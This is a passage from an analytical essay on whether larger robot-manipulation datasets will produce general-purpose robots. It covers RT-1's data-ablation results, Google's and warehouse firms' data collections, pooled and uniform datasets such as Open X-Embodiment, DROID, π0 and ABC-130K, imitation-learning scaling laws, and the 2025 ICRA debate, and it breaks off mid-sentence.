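Brohan and colleagues then retrained RT-1 on less data, which makes this the period's most informative experiment on scale. In one series they capped the demonstrations for each task but kept every task, and in another they dropped a quarter of the tasks while keeping nearly all the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

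| Training data | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Extra clutter | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97 | 76 | 83 | 59 |
| 51% of demonstrations, all tasks | 71 | 52 | 39 | 59 |
| 37% of demonstrations, all tasks | 55 | 57 | 35 | 47 |
| 22% of demonstrations, all tasks | 59 | 14 | 31 | 41 |
| 97% of demonstrations, 75% of tasks | 86 | 67 | 42 | 53 |

Dropping a quarter of the tasks removed only 3% of the demonstrations but lowered the average over the three harder tests from 73% to 54%. Removing half the demonstrations lowered it about as much, to 50%. Brohan and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity. I'd put more weight on the last column, where going from 51% of the demonstrations to all of them did not improve performance against new backgrounds, presumably because the extra demonstrations came from the same few counters. That test had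 only 22 tasks, each worth 4.5 points, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

In the same work, data from a different robot arm helped only when combined with RT-1's own demonstrations. When Brohan and colleagues trained RT-1 only on QT-Opt's successful grasps, which came from the other arm, it never succeeded at picking objects from a bin with the Everyday Robots machine. Adding those grasps to RT-1's own demonstrations raised bin-picking success from 22% to 39%.

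RT-1 only partly met the standard for zero-shot performance set by GPT-3. It could recombine what it had seen, but Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that it could not produce a completely new motion and that its tasks were not very dexterous.

### OpenAI, Everyday Robots and the warehouses

In July 2021, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba disclosed that the company had disbanded the robotics team he had led, which was best known for a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. He said that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a lack of data was holding robotics back.

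OpenAI's experience is weak evidence against the claim that large robot datasets will produce a breakthrough, because the company never built a large collection of real manipulation data. Its Rubik's Cube hand learned in simulation. OpenAI decided that such a collection was out of reach and put its effort into fields with more data, which eventually produced the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark.

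The end of Everyday Robots is harder for believers in data to explain, because it had robots, buildings and years of funding. Hans Peter Brøndmo, who ran it, described the goal as "general purpose learning robots" and reported that learning was getting faster. An early effort had taken the equivalent of four months of robot time to learn a simple grasp with 75% success, while a later robot learned to open doors with 90% success after less than a day of real-world practice. Alphabet closed the company in early 2023 during a wider round of cost-cutting and moved some of its people and technology into Google's research teams. The closure doesn't prove that the approach had failed, but Alphabet would have been less likely to close the company if the robots had been close to doing general work.

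Warehouse companies found a better business model, since customers paid for the work that produced the data. Covariant, which the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel co-founded in 2017, supplied the software for picking arms in many customers' warehouses and trained shared models on the arms' recordings. In 2024 it announced a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on this data and material from the internet. A few months later Amazon hired Abbeel and two other founders and licensed the company's models. The 22 years of recordings from Goldberg's package-sorting machines come to roughly 190,000 hours. These machines did useful work at a scale no research robot had approached, but they only picked things up and put them somewhere else.

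### The argument from a decade of collection

This record supports an argument against the claim that more data will produce a breakthrough. One of the richest companies in the world collected robot data for years, with excellent researchers and its own supply of robots. It gathered data through trial and error, then across many tasks at once, then in real offices, and then from human demonstrations. Warehouse firms collected far more. None of this produced a robot that could enter an unfamiliar kitchen and do an unfamiliar job. If supporters of the claim can answer every disappointing result by asking for more data, no result could count against it.

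People who worked on these systems concede the argument's main premise. Levine and Herzog wrote in *Robotic deep RL at scale* (2023) that robots trained by reinforcement learning were still absent from everyday settings. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who co-wrote the RT-1 paper, placed robotics somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Robotics Research Update, with Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind*. As late as 2026, Fu wrote that robots "do not yet benefit from the same scaling paradigm" as language and vision models. But Gopalakrishnan and Fu both blame a shortage of data, an explanation that people who make the argument consider an excuse. The best way to judge whether the explanation is right is to work out how much data there was.

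RT-1 reports the size of its dataset in demonstrations, which makes it the hard one to convert into hours. It gives a measured human speed of 2 to 4 seconds per task, and at that speed the whole dataset would be only 70 to 145 hours long. Teleoperation is slower, so a more generous guess is 15 seconds per demonstration, or about 540 hours in total. Each of the 13 robots would then have recorded seven minutes of data per working day, from 28 demonstrations. That is close to the newsletter estimate for the average robot in AgiBot's data factory.

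| Google collection | Robots | Attempts | Hours | Source of the movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping study, 2016 | 6 to 14 | 800,000 | 3,000 | Practice |
| QT-Opt, 2018 | 7 | 580,000 | 800 | Practice |
| MT-Opt, 2021 | 7 | 800,000 | 9,600 | Practice |
| RT-1, 2022 | 13 | 130,000 | about 540 | Demonstrations |
| Waste sorting, published 2023 | 23 | 570,000 | 9,500 | Practice |

All five together total about 23,000 hours. The later models trained on 270,000 and 500,000 hours of manipulation, roughly 12 and 21 times as much. The gap is far wider if only demonstrations count, since 500,000 hours is more than 900 times RT-1's 540 hours. At the Chinese teleoperation price of $117 an hour, a laboratory could now buy 540 hours for about $63,000.

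The collections also grew slowly. Google's largest went from 3,000 hours in 2016 to 9,600 in 2021. Under the scaling law for language, tripling the data lowers loss by only about 10%. Kaplan and colleagues varied their data a thousandfold within a single study. So nobody in this period ran the experiment needed to test the data claim, which is to increase the amount and variety of manipulation data by several orders of magnitude.

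This answers the charge that believers are making excuses, at least for Google's collections. The warehouse data is a harder case, because 190,000 hours is not a small dataset even by later standards, but almost all of it shows one kind of job. It would count heavily against the data claim if someone had trained a robot on it, expected the robot to handle laundry and dishes, and seen it fail. As far as I know, nobody has run that test, and the claim doesn't imply that sorting parcels teaches a robot to fold laundry.

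Three things were missing besides hours, and the experiments of the period give some idea of how much each mattered.

The best-documented factor is the variety of the data. Google's grasping arms picked objects from bins, and RT-1's robots worked mainly in copies of one kitchen. RT-1's performance fell about as much when it was trained on fewer tasks as when it was trained on half the demonstrations, and adding demonstrations from the same kitchen counters did not improve its performance with new backgrounds.

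Before RT-1, the large datasets also had no human demonstrations of skilled work. Practice made QT-Opt excellent at grasping because even a random gripper closes on something useful perhaps one time in five. Random movement will practically never fold a shirt, so a robot practising that from scratch gets no reward to learn from. Sorting rubbish was also too hard to learn from scratch. Herzog and colleagues started with a scripted grasping program that worked about 20% of the time, added simulated practice, and then trained the robots on easier tasks, such as grasping anything at all, until they sorted rubbish often enough to improve.

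The models were tiny, and most had little pretraining. QT-Opt's network had 1.2 million parameters, a fiftieth as many as the network that won ImageNet in 2012. RT-1's had 35 million, still fewer than the ImageNet winner and 5,000 times fewer than GPT-3, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot. Networks that small might not have made good use of a much larger dataset. They had also been pretrained on, at most, some labelled photographs and sentences, whereas RT-2, Google's successor to RT-1, was a vision-language-action model (VLA), built from a model already trained on images and text from the web.

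The results from this period support a narrower conclusion than the one critics draw. Collecting many attempts in a few settings makes a robot very good in those settings but helps it much less elsewhere. Repeating one task ten thousand times in a data factory would likely have the same result. These results don't show that far larger and more varied collections would fail, because there were none to test.

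The results from this period don't show that larger datasets would succeed. RT-1's data took 17 months to collect and covered about 700 instructions, nearly all of them forms of picking and placing, and the model still could not make a motion it had never been shown. If every new kind of motion needs its own demonstrations, a dataset could grow a thousandfold and still leave out most of what people do with their hands at home.

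## From 2023: pooled datasets and uniformly collected ones

After RT-1, a laboratory that wanted more variety than a few kitchen counters could supply had two options. It could pool its recordings with those of other laboratories, which takes little extra work because the data already exist, but mixes different arms, cameras and labelling practices. Or it could collect new data with the same robot, cameras and instructions everywhere, which takes more work and limits the data to one type of robot. Researchers have since tried both on a large scale. The results mostly favour using the same hardware in many different places, though robots have also learned useful skills from recordings of quite different machines.

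### RT-2: movements written as text

The first advance of 2023, *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), reused RT-1's robot data but replaced its small network with models already trained on images and text from the web, the largest with 55 billion parameters. These models produce text, so the researchers wrote the robot's movements as text. Each movement consists of the hand's shift along three axes, its rotation about three axes and the opening of the gripper. The software divides the range of each into 256 steps and records only the step's number. Given a camera image and an instruction to pick up a can, the model outputs a short row of whole numbers, which the robot's software turns back into a movement. The researchers also kept training the model to answer questions about web pictures so that it would not lose what it had learned from them.

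RT-2 matched RT-1 on familiar instructions and succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places. It could also follow instructions such as "move apple to 3", although the demonstrations included no instructions of that kind. But it learned no new motions from the web data. Brohan and colleagues attributed this to too little variety in the skills in the robot data.

### Open X-Embodiment

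*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. The combined dataset has more than a million episodes (recordings of single attempts) from 22 kinds of robot. Most episodes show picking and placing, but a minority show skills such as wiping and assembling.

To train one model on all this data, the researchers reduced each recording to one camera view and seven numbers for the movement of the hand and gripper. They did not reconcile the numbers any further, so the numbers might describe a position in one dataset and a speed in another, and the axes could point in different directions. The same seven numbers could therefore move two robots in very different ways, and the model had to learn from the pictures which convention applied.

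O'Neill and colleagues retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine of the robots and tested the resulting models, RT-1-X and RT-2-X, in 3,600 physical trials on six robots. Laboratories with little data of their own gained most. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own model on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. Where a robot already had a large dataset, pooling made the smaller model, RT-1-X, perform worse, as the success rates (in per cent) below show.

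| Test | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled and web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google robot, RT-1 skills | 92 | 73 | 91 |
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30 | 27 | 30 |

RT-1-X had 35 million parameters, too few to fit data from so many robots. RT-2-X had 55 billion and its performance did not drop, but it was also trained on web data, so pooling robot data doesn't fully explain its scores.

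A better test of pooling used tasks that appeared in Bridge, a dataset recorded on the small WidowX arm, but not in the Google robot's data. RT-2 succeeded at 27% of these tasks on the Google robot, and RT-2-X succeeded at 76%. When O'Neill and colleagues left Bridge out of RT-2-X's training data, its success rate fell to 43%. So the model had learned skills for one robot from demonstrations on another with a different body. Pretraining on robot data would need this kind of transfer to resemble pretraining on text.

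Pooling did not improve performance with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. Pooled robot data also could not replace web data. A 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2-X without web pretraining scored 0% on the borrowed skills and 1% in unfamiliar surroundings. O'Neill and colleagues did not test the models on a robot absent from the training data, and they had no rule for predicting when one robot's data would help another.

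### DROID

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a uniformly collected dataset. Thirteen institutions built 18 copies of one station, each with a Franka arm, a two-fingered gripper, three cameras and a virtual-reality headset whose controllers steer the arm. Each station sat on a wheeled desk so that the surroundings could change while the robot stayed the same. In a year, 50 people recorded 76,000 successful episodes, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. The paper counts two scenes in RT-1's data and about 300 in the whole Open X-Embodiment pool.

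The software encouraged variety. Collectors listed every task a scene allowed, and the program picked the next one at random so that they couldn't keep repeating the easiest. It also prompted them from time to time to move the desk or a camera, change the lighting, or add and remove objects. They moved to a new scene after about 20 minutes. The release also includes about 16,000 failed attempts, which are not part of the episode count.

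To test DROID, the researchers recorded 50 to 150 demonstrations of each of six tasks, such as closing a waffle maker or cooking lentils in a real kitchen. They trained one set of policies on these demonstrations alone, another on an equal mix of the demonstrations and DROID, and a third on an equal mix of the demonstrations and a curated selection from Open X-Embodiment. The policies trained with DROID beat the next best by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 when the testers added clutter or swapped objects.

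That comparison favors DROID because every test ran on a DROID station. The margin could come from the variety of scenes or from having the same arm and cameras in training and testing. In another experiment, Khazatsky and colleagues drew two samples of 7,362 episodes from DROID, one from 20 scenes and one from all of them. The policies trained on the more varied sample did better in altered conditions. Both samples came from the same kind of station, so here the variety of scenes made the difference.

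DROID still helped only as a supplement to the demonstrations that each task needed from the place where the robot would work. The researchers left open how to train a policy without those demonstrations.

### π0

Physical Intelligence had the money to build its own pool. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA trained on about 10,000 hours of the company's recordings, nearly 30 times as many hours as DROID contains. The recordings came from seven robot setups, with one or two arms and in some cases a mobile base. They covered 68 broad tasks; clearing a table, for example, counts as one task whatever dishes and rubbish are on it. Public datasets, including Open X-Embodiment and DROID, made up 9.1% of the training mixture.

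Since one company controlled the recordings, it could put them into a common form. Each movement had 18 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot, and the software filled the unused ones with zeros for simpler machines. It also stopped the commonest tasks from dominating. If a task on a particular robot had $n$ samples, its weight in training was proportional to

$$n^{0.43}$$

so a task with 100 times as many samples as another counted only about seven times as much.

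With no extra training for individual tasks, π0 scored nearly perfectly on folding a flattened T-shirt and on an easy version of clearing a table, over ten attempts each. OpenVLA, an older VLA, did far worse after training on the same data mixture. Black and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's design, which predicted one movement at a time, while π0 predicted 50.

π0 then learned new tasks through post-training, a narrower second stage of training. On the task of putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 was clearly better than competing models after one hour of demonstrations, but they caught up after five. Pretraining therefore saved several hours of data collection on that task but did not improve final performance. On some other tasks, it roughly doubled the score. The hardest tasks still required 100 hours or more of data each.

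In the same tests, OpenVLA and another model trained on Open X-Embodiment did worse than small policies trained from scratch on the new task. The cause could be the pooled data or the models' older designs, and Black and colleagues did not separate the two.

### AgiBot World and ABC-130K

Two later collections applied DROID's principle on an industrial scale. AgiBot recorded one of them, AgiBot World, on its own robots. The full release holds 1,003,672 episodes from more than 100 machines in over 100 real-world settings, according to *WALL-SS* (2026). *PRTS* (2026) lists 217 tasks and hands ranging from simple grippers to ones with fingers. An earlier release held a tenth as many episodes, and *Robometer* (2026) used about 34,000 of them to train a model that judges how well a robot is doing. *WALL-SS* used the full release as its main public data source for a model that predicts video of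 what a robot will do next. These projects mixed AgiBot World with other data, so their results don't show how much AgiBot World alone would improve a policy.

In June 2026 the company XDOF and its academic partners released ABC-130K. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest open collection of teleoperated data, with 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks, or 3,553 hours. Every episode comes from the same kind of station. According to XDOF, the station has two six-jointed arms with simple grippers, a camera above them and one on each wrist. It costs $8,000, compared with $30,000 for AgiBot's robot. The tasks include folding paper planes, unlocking a lockbox and pulling a credit card out of a wallet.

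| Collection | Size | Robots | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment, 2023 | over 1 million episodes | 22 kinds | about 300 scenes |
| DROID, 2024 | 76,000 episodes, 350 hours | one station | 564 scenes, 86 verbs |
| π0, 2024 | 10,000 hours | seven setups | 68 broad tasks |
| AgiBot World | 1 million episodes, 3,000 hours | AgiBot's own | 217 tasks, over 100 settings |
| ABC-130K, 2026 | 135,000 episodes, 3,553 hours | one station | 195 tasks |

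Episode counts are a poor guide to dataset size because episode lengths vary widely. The average episode lasts about 11 seconds in AgiBot World, 17 in DROID and 95 in ABC-130K. Task counts are also hard to compare, because DROID's is the number of different verbs in its instructions, while other projects drew up lists of whole jobs.

Allshire and colleagues developed their models on a larger, unreleased collection of 7,000 hours of demonstrations. They trained six designs on it and gave each 50 attempts at three tasks. One of the two best designs completed the task 74% of the time when throwing bottles into a bin, 23% when loading a dish rack and 2% when turning mugs the right way up. Averaged over the tasks, the six designs' success rates ranged from 0% to 33%, so testing only the worst design might have led to the conclusion that the data was useless.

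More pretraining did help with learning new tasks. Allshire and colleagues trained policies for four delicate tasks, including capping a pen and sorting LEGO bricks, from scratch, from a model pretrained on ABC-130K, and from one pretrained on the 7,000 hours. On all four tasks, the larger collection gave the best policy and training from scratch gave the worst. Two dataset sizes are too few to fit a curve, and the paper lists scaling laws for behavioural cloning as an open question.

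### For and against uniformity

The simplest argument for uniform collection is that the recorded movements mean the same thing throughout the dataset, because a single team with one robot can decide once how to label its data. A model trained on Open X-Embodiment has to use some of its capacity to work out each component dataset's conventions. Allshire and colleagues also complain that the pooled data varies widely in quality and has noisy instructions and movement records.

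Uniform collection also leaves fewer accidental clues. Suppose one laboratory only opens drawers, on a black table, and another only stacks cups, on a white one. A network trained on both could choose the task by the colour of the table and never learn to follow the instruction. Asked to stack cups on the black table, it might reach for a drawer. Allshire and colleagues had a similar problem when training a robot to fold boxes. They recorded the first demonstrations inside a cage and later corrections outside it. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because the policy responded to the difference in surroundings.

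Other laboratories can also use the data directly if they buy the same station. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) used 244 episodes from ABC-130K and 38 newly recorded ones to train a robot to put wireless earbuds in their case. The new episodes made up only 32 minutes of the 8.5 hours of training data. Sharing a station also makes testing easier. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a shared benchmark, includes both the DROID and ABC-130K stations and sets a standard format for each one's images and movements, so that different laboratories can test the same policy. Allshire and colleagues also built a simulated copy of their station. Across 12 versions of their models, success rates in simulation and on real robots had a correlation of 0.85. Simulation could therefore greatly reduce the physical testing that slows the field down.

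However, a uniform collection depends on one robot body. ABC-130K has no examples of using five fingers because its arms don't have five-fingered hands, and its recordings will become less useful when laboratories replace those arms. The Bridge result is the best evidence that excluding other robots' data hurts performance. The Google robot's success rate on skills from another arm's data was 33 points lower when that data was left out of training.

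A uniform collection may also teach a robot only one style. Because polished demonstrations contain few recoveries, Black and colleagues recommend varied, imperfect data for pretraining and consistent data for post-training. The box-folding work supports using consistent data for post-training. Even on identical stations, people folded boxes in different ways, and the pretrained model could not fold one. Allshire and colleagues recorded ten more hours under stricter instructions, which raised the robot's score to 24%. To improve it further, they used DAgger to add human corrections, which taught the robot how to recover from mistakes. Each round took 1 to 1.5 hours, and people had to steer for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second.

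The remaining objection to uniformly collected datasets is that they cover too few settings, and it is the easiest to meet. A station fixed to a laboratory floor records only that laboratory, but DROID's data came from 564 scenes, all recorded with one kind of arm on a wheeled desk. The case for uniform robots and cameras therefore seems fairly strong, at least until people agree on a better way to translate between robot bodies, though it doesn't extend to uniform surroundings.

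### What to vary

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how much different kinds of variety in the training data help. The study used over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 attempts by a real robot. The researchers recorded the demonstrations with handheld grippers, which are easy to carry.

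Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a capped bottle, tips its mouth into a mug as if pouring, and puts it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and sets it on a mouse pad, facing forward. Testers gave up to three points for each step, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum, so 1 is perfect.

For each task, Lin and colleagues recorded three sets of demonstrations. The first used 32 objects in one environment, the second used one object in 32 environments, and the third used 32 environments with a different object in each. They recorded about 120 demonstrations per item (an object, an environment or a pair of the two, depending on the set). From each set they trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 items, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations, and skipped combinations with too few demonstrations to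 be worth training. This gave 21 policies per set, and they tested each one 40 times with objects, environments or both that were not in its training data. The testers shuffled the policies and scored them without knowing which was which.

New objects were easier than new environments. Eight training objects were enough for a score of about 0.8 on both tasks, whereas eight training environments gave 0.69 for pouring and 0.60 for the mouse task. With 32 training objects or environments, every score was between 0.87 and 0.96.

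Lin and colleagues then fitted a power law to the shortfall from a perfect score. If $S$ is the score and $N$ the number of objects, environments or pairs of the two,

$$1 - S = \beta N^{-\alpha}$$

| What varied | Task | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Shortfall removed by doubling $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pouring | 0.825 | 0.703 | 39% |
| Objects | Mouse | 0.826 | 0.697 | 38% |
| Environments | Pouring | 1.180 | 0.844 | 44% |
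| Environments | Mouse | 0.827 | 0.466 | 28% |
| Both | Pouring | 1.068 | 0.579 | 33% |
| Both | Mouse | 1.263 | 0.683 | 38% |

These are steep improvements next to the language scaling law's 6% per doubling, though that law measures loss.

The fits are good, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99, but each uses only six points. Three of the six formulas also give a shortfall above 1 when $N$ is 1, which would mean a score below zero. The formulas shouldn't be trusted far outside the range of the data. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 in new environments with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. The same calculation gives about 3,200 for pouring. The study didn't test these forecasts, which assume that the shortfall keeps shrinking towards zero.

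Scores followed no such law as the number of demonstrations grew. In one experiment with 16 environments and four objects in each, a policy trained on 200 pouring demonstrations scored 0.76, and one trained on 6,400 scored 0.73. With one object per environment, scores stopped improving at around 400 demonstrations for 8 environment-object pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or roughly 50 per pair.

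Lin and colleagues relied on scores from physical trials because prediction error had misled them. One way of training the pouring policy gave an error of 0.0049 and a score of 0.72, while another gave a larger error of 0.006 but a much better score of 0.90. Allshire and colleagues similarly found that loss on held-out recordings began to rise during training while the robot was still improving, although two other measures of error did track its success. A scaling law for loss alone is therefore weak evidence that robots will get better at tasks.

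### Dividing a fixed budget

The raw scores allow comparison between policies trained on the same number of demonstrations. A team that can collect about 450 demonstrations of a task could record 114 in each of four places, 14 in each of 32, or something in between, with a different object in each place.

| Places | Demonstrations in each | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 114 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
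| 8 | about 57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading the demonstrations over 32 places more than doubles the mouse score. The pouring score improves between 4 and 16 places but is no better at 32. A team that collected about 900 demonstrations in only eight places would score 0.63 for pouring and 0.56 for the mouse, well below the scores from half as many demonstrations spread over 32 places.

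Spreading demonstrations across too many places can lower a policy's score. With only 114 demonstrations in total, the pouring policy scored 0.55 with 14 in each of 8 places, and 0.44 with three or four in each of 32. Lin and colleagues consider results from so few demonstrations unreliable, so the best number of places for a total this small is uncertain.

The table also leaves out the time spent moving between places. If packing up and moving takes as long as recording 20 demonstrations (an invented figure), four places with 114 demonstrations each take as much time as recording 536 demonstrations, which is roughly enough time for 16 places with 14 each. The 16 places still give better results, 0.64 against 0.59 for pouring and 0.82 against 0.39 for the mouse, but the difference for pouring is too small to mean much after 40 attempts. The case for visiting more places weakens as the robot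 gets harder to move, which is one reason to collect data with handheld grippers.

### One policy, one task

To check their advice, Lin and colleagues applied it to folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded both tasks in one afternoon, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. In eight new places with new objects, the robot folded the towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged the charger in 90%. The pouring and mouse policies succeeded in 85% and 92.5% of attempts. The policies thus generalized zero-shot to new objects and places from very little data. They also relied on a vision network pretrained on ordinary images from the web. Without that pretraining, the pouring score was 0.03 instead of 0.90. The policies were still far too unreliable for unattended work, and in one of the eight places the pouring policy succeeded only 40% of the time.

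The main limit is that each policy learned a single task. The towel policy can't unplug a charger, and the study doesn't show whether learning one task would make the other easier. Lin and colleagues didn't study new tasks because they thought doing so would take data from thousands of tasks.

At two person-afternoons per task, eight people could record a thousand simple tasks in a working year. But if each task had its own policy, none of the thousand policies would help with a new task. They would also fail too often to combine, since a chore made of ten steps, each with a 90% success rate, would succeed only 35% of the time. General skill requires a shared policy that learns each new task from less data because of the tasks it already knows. The skills transferred in Open X-Embodiment, π0's one-hour microwave training and the post-training gains from ABC-130K all suggest that this happens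 to some extent. None of those projects varied the number of training tasks step by step, as Lin and colleagues did with places and objects, so they don't show how many tasks would be enough.

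## 2025: roboticists argue over whether data will be enough

The robotics conference ICRA ended in Atlanta in May 2025 with a debate on the motion "Data will solve robotics and automation". By then, experiments had shown that varied data helps robots work in new places, but nobody had increased the number of tasks far enough to see where the gains would end. The speakers therefore argued mostly from precedent, principle and a few demonstrations. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues described the debate in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (*Science Robotics*, August 2025).

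Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech and Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT spoke for the motion. Aude Billard of EPFL, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT and Frank Park of Seoul National University spoke against it, and Ken Goldberg moderated. According to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's commentary on the video, each speaker had three minutes to defend an assigned side, then moved towards a personal view during questions. All six favoured some mixture of learning and hand-built models. Garg did so openly enough that The Robot Report's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics, data, and computing* (2025) puts him in the middle ground. The speeches are therefore a better guide to the available arguments than to the speakers' beliefs.

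### Arguments for the motion

The argument from history goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He observed that in one area of AI after another, methods that learn from data had overtaken methods built on human understanding of the problem. Vedder thinks the same is now happening in robot learning. At the debate, Tedrake said that anyone who watches enough successful demonstrations, day after day, starts believing in data. He added that roboticists might have to discard models they had spent years building.

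Kaelbling answered that robotics is not language and is "going to be way harder". Chris Paxton, who expects data to be enough eventually, gives one reason for the difficulty in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*. Describing the position of a two-armed mobile robot takes 18 numbers, plus six more for each loose object near it. If each number could take only ten values, a robot with five objects in front of it could face $10^{48}$ arrangements.

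Counts like this are weak evidence that data will fall short. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ passages of 100 tokens, but GPT-3 still learned to write because almost all of those passages are gibberish. Paxton also notes that only limited regions of the robot's space are useful. How much data a robot needs depends on how many situations call for a different movement, and nobody knows that number.

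Goldberg made a better objection at the next year's ICRA. According to 雷峰网's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, a Chinese report of the talk, he said that Tesla had recorded about 9 billion miles of driving, roughly 50 times as many as Waymo. Yet Waymo's cars often did better on measures such as how often a person has to take over. Friends at Waymo told him that the cars still rely heavily on conventional engineering. Goldberg acknowledged that they also carry laser rangefinders, so the comparison can't show how much the engineering contributed. But it suggests that a fiftyfold advantage in data may not make up for other differences.

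Tedrake's main argument was that skills learned on one task help with others. He showed a two-armed robot with simple grippers coring and slicing apples, adjusting its grip and cuts to each apple's size and firmness. MIT CSAIL reports that as his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand. That would partly address the problem of drift. Garg said data could also finally give a common base to the field, which he described as a set of communities with fractured approaches.

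Goldberg doubts that the public datasets show transfer between truly different skills. He co-authored Open X-Embodiment, which lists about 160,000 tasks, but in his 2026 talk he pointed out that the most common words in the task descriptions are "pick", "move" and "push". Most of the tasks involve putting one object on another. His doubt applies less to Tedrake's apple demonstration, since coring and slicing are clearly different from picking and placing. However, a stage demonstration can't separate the benefit of practising other tasks from the benefit of more recordings.

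Rus argued that engineers cannot write down the physics of much everyday work. Their equations hold only in controlled settings, and she said first-principles models cannot capture a task like folding laundry at all. Her laboratory instead uses sensors to record volunteers' gaze, muscle movement and fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables and pour liquids.

But a robot may not need exact physics. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes a later experiment by Goldberg's group, in which a general-purpose AI model watched brief footage of a robot using a sponge to clean ink from a metal bar. The model built a simulation of the scene, and AI agents used it to improve the robot's program before running it on the real machine. In one trial the robot pushed the bar over, because a bar's mass can't be reliably judged from video. That problem came from the rigid bar, while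 a rough simulation of the soft sponge seems to have been good enough. Wiping with a sponge is much easier than folding a shirt, though, so the experiment doesn't refute Rus's example.

### Arguments against it

Billard compared a dataset to a library and each recording to a book. Owning more books doesn't help someone who doesn't extract the knowledge in them, and she calls that extracted knowledge a model. She also said that "it is the new data that gives you new information", so adding data indiscriminately is wasteful.

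The experiments by Lin and colleagues support her on the second point. Extra demonstrations soon stopped helping unless they were recorded in new places. But demonstrations in new places are also more data, so her objection mainly applies to data factories that repeat the same task. A supporter of the motion could accept it and ask for a larger, more varied dataset.

Kaelbling was concerned about safety. "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't," she said. When someone in the audience raised the same worry, Goldberg mentioned a demonstration in which a lightweight robot shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor, using conventional control and no learning. He jokingly proposed that somebody repeat it the following year with a learned policy.

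Such a guarantee holds only if the robot's model of its surroundings is accurate, though. Software can prove that a planned path keeps a razor 5 millimetres from an ear, but the razor could still cut the ear if the camera has misjudged the ear's position by a centimetre. Rus's point about assumptions collapsing in the real world applies here too. Engineers can also limit the speed and force of any movement a learned policy proposes, which makes injuries less likely without hand-building the skill. Safety therefore seems to me a good reason to keep some engineering in the robot, but only weak evidence that learning will fail.

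Park argued that robots shouldn't have to relearn known physics. Engineers already understand motion, force and compliance (how far something gives when pushed), and can build that knowledge in. In *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*, an interview with Scallan (2026), Goldberg says this helps because a model that works in one position also works in another once the software transforms the coordinates. If a mug moves 30 centimetres and turns 40 degrees, the program moves and turns its planned grasp by the same amounts. A policy without that geometry built in has to learn it from examples in enough different positions.

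Garg answered that researchers who insist on theory first end up in "analysis paralysis" on complicated tasks, so a long period of empirical work has to come before the science. Rus and Tedrake pointed to sailing ships and early engines, which people built long before they understood the principles. Tedrake added that embracing data "does not mean know-nothingism". This argument is persuasive for cloth and food, where the theory is missing, but it doesn't justify using data to learn geometry that everyone already knows.

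Another argument is that animals learn from very little data. A three-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 13,000 hours of experience, a twentieth of the 270,000 hours behind one of the 2025 robot models. Yet most three-year-olds handle unfamiliar cups and toys better than any robot. Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of data and priors, which are what a learner knows or assumes before seeing any data, and asked what the right trade-off between the two is.

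One reply is that evolution supplied the child's priors over hundreds of millions of years. Pretraining might do the same for a robot, in which case the child's 13,000 hours should be compared with the robot's post-training. Someone at the debate asked how much fluid dynamics a bird knows. Billard answered that the bird does have a model of the air in its brain, though it isn't written in equations. But if that counts as a model, so does whatever a large network learns about shirts, and the remaining disagreement is about whether engineers or training should supply the model.

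### Rare situations

Park's other main argument, which is harder to answer, is that a policy can handle more than 99% of cases and still fail disastrously in the rest, as self-driving cars have done. Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet* reports that the first 90% of self-driving capability came fairly quickly, and that each later step was harder and more expensive.

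The amount of data needed depends on how quickly situations become rarer. Suppose we rank every kind of situation from the commonest down, and the kind at rank $k$ turns up with a probability proportional to $1/k^s$, where $s$ is greater than 1. After a robot has recorded $n$ situations, the chance that the next one is of a kind it has never recorded falls roughly as

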